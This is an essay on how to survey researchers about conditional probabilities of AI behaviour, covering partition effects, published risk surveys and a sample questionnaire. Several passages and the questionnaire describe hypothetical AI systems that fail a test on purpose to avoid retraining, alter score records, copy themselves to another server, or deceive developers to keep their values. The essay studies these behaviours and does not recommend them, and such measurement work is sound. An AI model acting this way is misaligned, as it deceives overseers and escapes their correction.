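Definitions matter most for "aligned", because people use the word in at least two senses. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI scheming, observes that "good people sometimes scheme". An AI with good values might deceive its developers to stop them from replacing those values, whereas a corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its developers, would not. Suppose researchers put the chance of failing the test on purpose at 10% for the AI with good values and 0.1% for the corrigible one. Those who take "aligned" to mean "having good values" would report a ratio of 3 and reach a final probability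 of 25%, while those who take it to mean "corrigible" would report 300 and reach 97%.

If half of the respondents adopted each reading, the average aligned answer would be about 5%. The weighted average predicts a similar figure, 6.7%, for people who all believe 1% and see a list of five behaviours. A surveyor would therefore need the individual answers to distinguish the two explanations. Two readings should produce one cluster near 10% and another near zero, while a weighted average that gives the even split a similar weight for everyone should produce a single cluster. Answers of exactly 0% would also be evidence against the weighted average, which cannot produce them.

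Uncertainty could blur this contrast. Enke and Graeber (2023) found in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that people move further towards the even split when they are less sure of their own reasoning, and Zihlmann's urn experiment replicated the result. The likelihood ratio depends most on how sure respondents are about aligned systems. With five behaviours listed, giving the even split a weight of 0.5 under misalignment and 0.1 under alignment produces a ratio of 8.6. Swapping the two weights reduces it to 2.8.

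The "1 in X" format leads to the sharpest disagreement. When college graduates switched to it, their estimates of two small risks fell sharply but kept roughly the same proportion to each other. If both likelihoods here shrank by a common factor, the ratio would stay the same. But 30% is easy to write as "about 1 in 3", so it may not change in the new format, while the aligned answer falls from 1% to 1 in 10,000 or less. The ratio would then rise at least a hundredfold. Advocates of the even-split account would consider a higher ratio more accurate, because they expect percentages to understate the evidence. If respondents have no settled probability, the new ratio would be no more trustworthy than the old one. The low ratio of 3 may already have been an accurate report from a researcher who takes "aligned" to mean "having good values".

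## How conditional judgments about AI have been elicited, and how to limit the distortion

No published study appears to have randomly varied the wording or the list of behaviours in questions about how an AI system would behave given aligned or misaligned goals. But researchers have collected other conditional judgments about AI, and these suggest which distortions to expect from people who know the field.

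### Choosing between catastrophes

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divide probability among five scenarios and a catch-all, "other scenarios". Three of the five scenarios involved AI systems pursuing goals that people did not want them to have, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse.

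An even split over six options gives each about 17%. The mean answers were 15% to 18% for the five named scenarios and 25% for the catch-all. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misdirected goals a combined 50%, which also matches an even split.

Most respondents nevertheless did not split their probability evenly across the scenarios. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Under the weighted-average formula, an answer of 5% with six options implies a weight of at most 0.3 on the even split. The averages were close to 17% largely because respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely.

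A smaller weight could still affect the results. If the survey had merged the three scenarios about misdirected goals into one, leaving four options, an even split would have given such goals 25% instead of 50%. A weight of 0.2 on the even split would have lowered the answer by five percentage points.

Respondents gave the catch-all category more probability than any named scenario, whereas people who judged car failures had neglected their catch-all. These respondents worked in the field, and several described further scenarios in comments, most of them scenarios that nobody had written up publicly. The organisers had also asked people not to estimate any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, which may have removed the answers most likely to be biased towards an even split across the categories.

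The supposition itself was harder to interpret. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that humanity could have prevented by building an aligned AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had meant to include such cases, but agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. They also acknowledged that the scenarios partly overlapped, so two people with the same beliefs could have assigned the same catastrophe to different options.

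### Multiplying conditional steps

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened. The first five steps have to happen by 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities becomes feasible | 65% |
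| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, though Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the steps got products ranging from well under 1% to more than 75%. The fourth step resembles a question about how a system would behave given certain goals, but it assumes that alignment is difficult in general, not that a particular system is misaligned.

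Critics object that a long chain of conditional steps makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and they don't fully account for the earlier steps having happened, which often makes the later ones more likely. They may also overlook ways to reach the same outcome without one of the steps.

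A pull toward the even split could make the first of these errors large. Suppose someone believes each of six steps has a 90% chance, which gives a product of 53%. If they treat each step as a yes-or-no question and give the even split of 50% a weight of 0.3, they will report 78% for each step, and the product falls to 23%. The same pull raises the product when the steps are unlikely. Six steps at 10% each have a product of one in a million, but the reported 22% for each gives about one in 9,000.

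Defenders of the method can reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is exact for any number of steps, so any error comes from the individual judgments. They can also reply that someone who listed six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control would get a low probability of safety by the same mechanism. Both replies are correct, but neither shows that people judge the steps well. A survey could test whether the chain lowers estimates by asking a random half of its respondents about the six steps to catastrophe and the other half a single question about the same catastrophe. If it does, the product of the steps should be lower than the answer to the single question.

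Choosing the steps also means choosing a partition. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* discusses how people build different models of the same question, and suggests taking another person's breakdown, filling in one's own probabilities and looking at the result. A surveyor who gives everyone the same breakdown cannot tell how much the answers depend on it.

### How evidence would change a forecast

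In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete would be scheming. Greenblatt describes the essay as a quantitative account of how evidence might change this estimate.

Statements of this kind contain likelihoods, even if the forecaster never gives them. Suppose a forecaster who thinks scheming is 25% likely expects a suspicious test result with a probability of 40%, and says that it would raise the 25% to 40%. A clean result must then lower it to 15%, because the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average 25%. Bayes' rule also gives the likelihoods:

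chance of a suspicious result if scheming = 40% × 40% / 25% = 64%,

chance of a suspicious result if not scheming = 40% × 60% / 75% = 32%.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 2. A surveyor could use this calculation to check likelihoods that the same person gave directly.

A likelihood ratio can also describe a change of mind that has already happened. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a fall from about 25% to about 15% in the writer's probability that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold would be scheming. That is equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.53. The 25% figure is only what the writer "might have guessed in 2022", so hindsight may have affected it.

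The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgments more systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and selected the most promising for a longer survey, in which eight superforecasters and 11 experts estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Beforehand, the experts had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 17% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

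Two of the events concern how AI systems behave. In one, developers or experts conclude by 2030, after a costly incident, that a leading laboratory's system acted deceptively. In the other, developers have to shut down an expensive system by 2050 because it sought power, for example by hoarding resources or spreading copies of itself.

| Event | Group | Average chance of the event | Average factor by which it multiplies extinction risk |
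|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Superforecasters | 32% | 3.2 |
| Deception | Experts | 66% | 1.1 |
| Power-seeking | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 |
| Power-seeking | Experts | 54% | 1.4 |

The experts thought that deception was likely but that they would learn little from it about whether AI will cause extinction. Their answers imply that the probability of deception is roughly 73% (66% × 1.1) if AI goes on to cause extinction and about 65% if it doesn't. These probabilities are conditional on extinction, not on a system's goals, and only five experts answered each question. But they illustrate how someone can be very worried about AI and still regard deceptive behaviour as weak evidence.

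The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 32% × 3.2, or 102%, which is impossible. The survey software had checked every person's answers for this mistake, so the problem comes from averaging the likelihood ratios, and anyone who averages them will face it. For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to an event in which AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, but said it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven expected no change on average, yet the group's mean was a thirteenfold increase.

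Seven of the superforecasters later divided 100% among sixteen scenarios, one for each combination of four events, and judged the risk of extinction in each. The group's overall risk came out at 0.94%, up from 0.25%. Unpacking could produce such a rise, because the scenarios spell out ways extinction could happen, but more than six months of AI news had also passed. Only two people had changed their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes could have raised the average individual estimate to about 0.8% at most. The rest of the increase arose because the institute averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately before multiplying.

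When asked to suppose that there would be no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070, on average the experts raised their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 1.5, while the superforecasters lowered theirs to 0.8 times their previous level. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have inferred that such a world probably had no general AI at all. A question about how an AI system would behave given certain goals could cause similar confusion if it doesn't say how capable the system is.

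In 2025 the institute ran a pilot with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The estimates changed little when participants supposed a high score on a benchmark of day-long tasks, because many already expected one.

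The groups remained far apart on extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% and the experts' were above 18%, and supposing a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. In their written reasons, the experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence existed, while the superforecasters disagreed about this. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the groups imagined different scenarios. METR warns that the sample was small and that participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

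### Traits without goals

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, about 650 researchers judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. They chose from five probability ranges. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance" (40% to 60%). Grace and colleagues note that it is arguably the most sinister of the traits, because a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction depends on it.

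A likelihood ratio can't be calculated from the answers, because the question didn't specify the systems' goals. Suppose two researchers both give a system a 30% chance of seeking power. One thinks that half of all systems will be misaligned, and that 60% of the misaligned systems and none of the aligned ones will seek power, so for this researcher power-seeking proves misalignment. The other thinks the chance is 30% whatever the system's goals, so power-seeking is no evidence of misalignment.

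The phrase "at least some" also makes the answers unsuitable for judging a single system. If each of ten leading systems had an independent 3% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one would do so would be 26%. The lowest range includes everything below 10%, so it does not distinguish 5% from 1 in 10,000.

### How people judge conditional probabilities

Fox and Levav found that people also cross out possibilities and count the rest in problems other than the card game described earlier. This gives the right probability only if the remaining possibilities are equally likely.

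In one of their problems, three companies have each developed a cancer drug, and a laboratory has found that drug A is better than drug C. What is the chance that A is the best of the three? Someone who lists "A is best", "B is best" and "C is best" crosses out the last and answers one half. The right answer is two thirds, because the three drugs can be ranked in six ways, A beats C in three of them, and A comes first in two of those three.

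Random halves of several classes of business students saw different wordings of this problem and two others. The students had recently studied conditional probability or were taking a course that used it.

| Problem | Correct answer | Correct with the usual wording | Correct with wording that suggests a finer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is drug A the best of three, given that it beats C? | 2/3 | 10% | 23% |
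| Are both of a man's two children boys, given that at least one is? | 1/3 | 3% | 31% |
| Is the hidden side of a card red, given that the visible side is? | 2/3 | 3% | 27% |

The better wording of the first problem asked about the ranking of the drugs. In their explanations, 60% of the students explicitly divided up the possibilities, and 70% of those gave exactly the answer their list implied. No student who reported an explicit calculation got the right answer.

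How people learn the condition also matters. In a second run of the card game, 66% of participants gave the wrong answer of one third when the dealer turned over two cards that were not the ace. When the dealer only pointed at the two cards and said they were not the ace, 48% gave that answer, and the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 26%. A vivid description of an aligned system might likewise encourage respondents to rule out too many behaviours, although nobody has tested this.

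These puzzles differ from questions about AI because their possibilities are easy to count. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao and colleagues, 2009), which came before their study of supposing and learning, compared two ways of getting a conditional probability. People either estimated it directly or estimated the probabilities from which it could be calculated, and the direct estimates were closer to the truth. Zhao and colleagues also point out that in many situations the possibilities are hard to count. For a survey, the greater accuracy of direct estimates favours asking how likely a behaviour is if the system is misaligned, over asking how likely it is that a system is misaligned and behaves that way, and then dividing by the probability that it is misaligned.

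Another common mistake is to ask how well the evidence fits a hypothesis but neglect how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom discuss this in *Hypothesis Evaluation from a Bayesian Perspective* (1983), a review of how people's reasoning can depart from Bayes' rule. Someone who makes this mistake will treat a deliberate wrong answer as a sign of misalignment because a misaligned system would give one, without considering how often an aligned system would do the same. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom also argue that psychologists have used labels such as "confirmation bias" for several different errors. A surveyor should therefore work out which judgment is going wrong before choosing a remedy.

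### Designing the question

The most basic remedy is to describe the system. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in ESPAI and later regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios did not make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when. The reactions to METR's acceleration scenario and to the absence of aligned AI also suggest that respondents fill such gaps with different assumptions. A fuller description should reduce these differences, but it can also unpack an outcome and make it seem more likely, so both suppositions need the same description.

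The two questions also need the same list of behaviours. For the researcher in the earlier example, whose likelihoods are 30% and 1%, listing five behaviours under both suppositions reduced the ratio from 30 to 4.0. Shortening only the aligned question's list to two behaviours would reduce the ratio further, to 1.7, while shortening only the misaligned question's list to two would raise it to 5.4. Using one list removes this source of error, although respondents may still rule out different entries under each supposition.

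A catch-all option is necessary if the answers have to add up to 100%, but the evidence is mixed on whether people use it properly. Garage mechanics neglected it, and few ESPAI respondents wrote in an extra scenario, but the researchers who judged catastrophe scenarios gave it a quarter of the probability. Anyone who splits probability evenly across the options will also give the catch-all an equal share. The best compromise is probably a short list of distinct behaviours plus a catch-all with one or two examples.

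Randomly varying the list has the best support, because it has revealed partition effects in many experiments, including Ding and Feldman's replication. It shows how large the distortion is, which no single version of a question can do, but it doesn't remove the distortion from anyone's answer.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Once a survey has used two lists, analysts can try to remove the effect. With Clemen and Ulu's weighted average, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the mean answers for the same behaviour on lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ outcomes. Then

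*w* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (1/*n*₁ − 1/*n*₂),

*p* = (*m*₁ − *w*/*n*₁) / (1 − *w*).

Suppose the mean answer for deliberate failure under aligned goals is 15.7% when the question lists two outcomes and 6.7% when it lists five. The answers differ by 9 points and the even shares (50% and 20%) differ by 30, so *w* is 9/30, or 0.3, and *p*, the group's own estimate, is 1%.

The correction is sensitive to sampling error when *p* is small. If chance raised the second mean from 6.7% to 7.7%, the estimate would be 3.2%. If chance lowered it to 5.7%, the estimate would be below zero. An error of one percentage point is quite likely, since that is the standard error of the mean for 100 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 10 points.

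The corrected estimate also depends on the formula. If the log-odds version is right, the same two means imply a weight of 0.69 and an estimate of about 0.5%, which would double the likelihood ratio. A third group with a list of ten would hardly help to choose between the formulas, because the weighted average predicts an answer of 3.7% and the log-odds version predicts about 4%. Analysts can therefore use the correction to show that a reported ratio is probably too low, but not to produce a reliable replacement.

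### Ratios, small odds and ranges

Surveyors could avoid the list by asking how many times more likely the behaviour is under misaligned goals. No study has tested this on AI researchers. The question requires respondents to compare the two suppositions, which makes it harder to neglect one of them. But a ratio question has its own neutral answer, 1, and any example ratios could become anchors. Some respondents might also compare odds while others compare probabilities. For likelihoods of 90% and 30%, the ratio of probabilities is 3 and the ratio of odds is 21. Asking for the ratio is therefore more useful as a check on separately stated likelihoods. If someone answers 30% and 1% but says the behaviour is "about three times" as likely under misaligned goals, software can show them the conflict and invite them to revise either answer. The institute's survey used a similar prompt for incoherent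 forecasts.

A "1 in X" scale can record very small probabilities, but college graduates' answers fell enormously when the organisers introduced it together with a list of examples. Until the scale is tested on AI researchers, it should go to a randomly chosen part of the sample, without examples, while everyone else answers in percent with decimals. Any difference between the groups can then be traced to the format.

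Reporting ranges keeps readers from mistaking a fragile average for a consensus, though it doesn't correct any bias. Analysts should calculate a likelihood ratio for each person and report the median and the middle half of those ratios. The superforecaster who predicted a hundredfold increase would then count as one opinion among eight. Each respondent can also give a lowest and highest reasonable value, though people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

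It is difficult to pay people for accuracy when nobody can find out the answer. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for predicting each other's judgments. This could encourage effort on questions about an AI's goals. But if a list of two behaviours pulls everyone's answers towards 50%, the best prediction of those answers includes that pull, so the method would reward forecasters for reproducing the distortion as well as for insight.

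### A sample questionnaire

The following questionnaire is short enough to add to a larger survey. Everyone reads the same introduction:

*A company has trained an AI system that can do most of the work of its own researchers. Before releasing it, the company gives it one test of scientific skill. During the test, the system finds a document that says the company will retrain it if it scores highly. Nobody has told it to score badly.*

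*The system is "aligned" if it has the goals its developers intended, including accepting correction from them. It is "misaligned" if it has at least one lasting goal that conflicts with those. That goal may be narrow or broad, and the system may or may not plan ahead to protect it.*

Respondents then answer five questions, with the order of the first two chosen at random:

1. Suppose the system is aligned. Divide 100% among the behaviours below, choosing the first that applies. You may use decimals.
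   - It gives at least one wrong answer on purpose.
   - It does its best on the test but alters the record of its score.
   - It does its best and leaves the record alone, but copies itself to another server.
   - It does its best and does none of these things.
   - Anything else, such as refusing to take the test.
2. Suppose the system is misaligned. Divide 100% among the same behaviours.
3. How many times as likely is a deliberate wrong answer if the system is misaligned as it is if the system is aligned? You may give a number below 1, or say that an aligned system would never do it.
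4. For each of your two probabilities of a deliberate wrong answer, what are the lowest and highest values you would consider reasonable?
5. What kind of misaligned system did you have in mind, and did you rule out any behaviours completely?

The definition of "aligned" includes accepting correction because respondents might otherwise imagine a system that deceives its developers for good reasons. A system that meets the definition might still fail deliberately, for example if it takes the document as a hint that the company wants a low score. The phrase "the first that applies" makes the behaviours mutually exclusive, which was difficult to do in the survey of catastrophe scenarios.

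The survey software assigns each person to one of three groups and keeps them there for both suppositions.

| Group | Behaviours offered | Format |
|---|---|---|
| A | All five | Percent |
| B | "A deliberate wrong answer" and "anything else" | Percent |
| C | The same two as group B | "1 in X" for a deliberate wrong answer |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of the list, and comparing B with C measures the effect of the format. With 600 respondents, each group would have about 200 people. If answers had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of 1.5 points, small enough to detect the nine-point difference between A and B expected on the aligned question if the weight is 0.3.

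Analysts would publish each group's results separately, along with the share of people who answered 0% for aligned systems, since those answers have no finite ratio. They could then compare each person's ratio with their answer to question 3, and use the answers to question 5 to see whether people with very different ratios were thinking of different systems.
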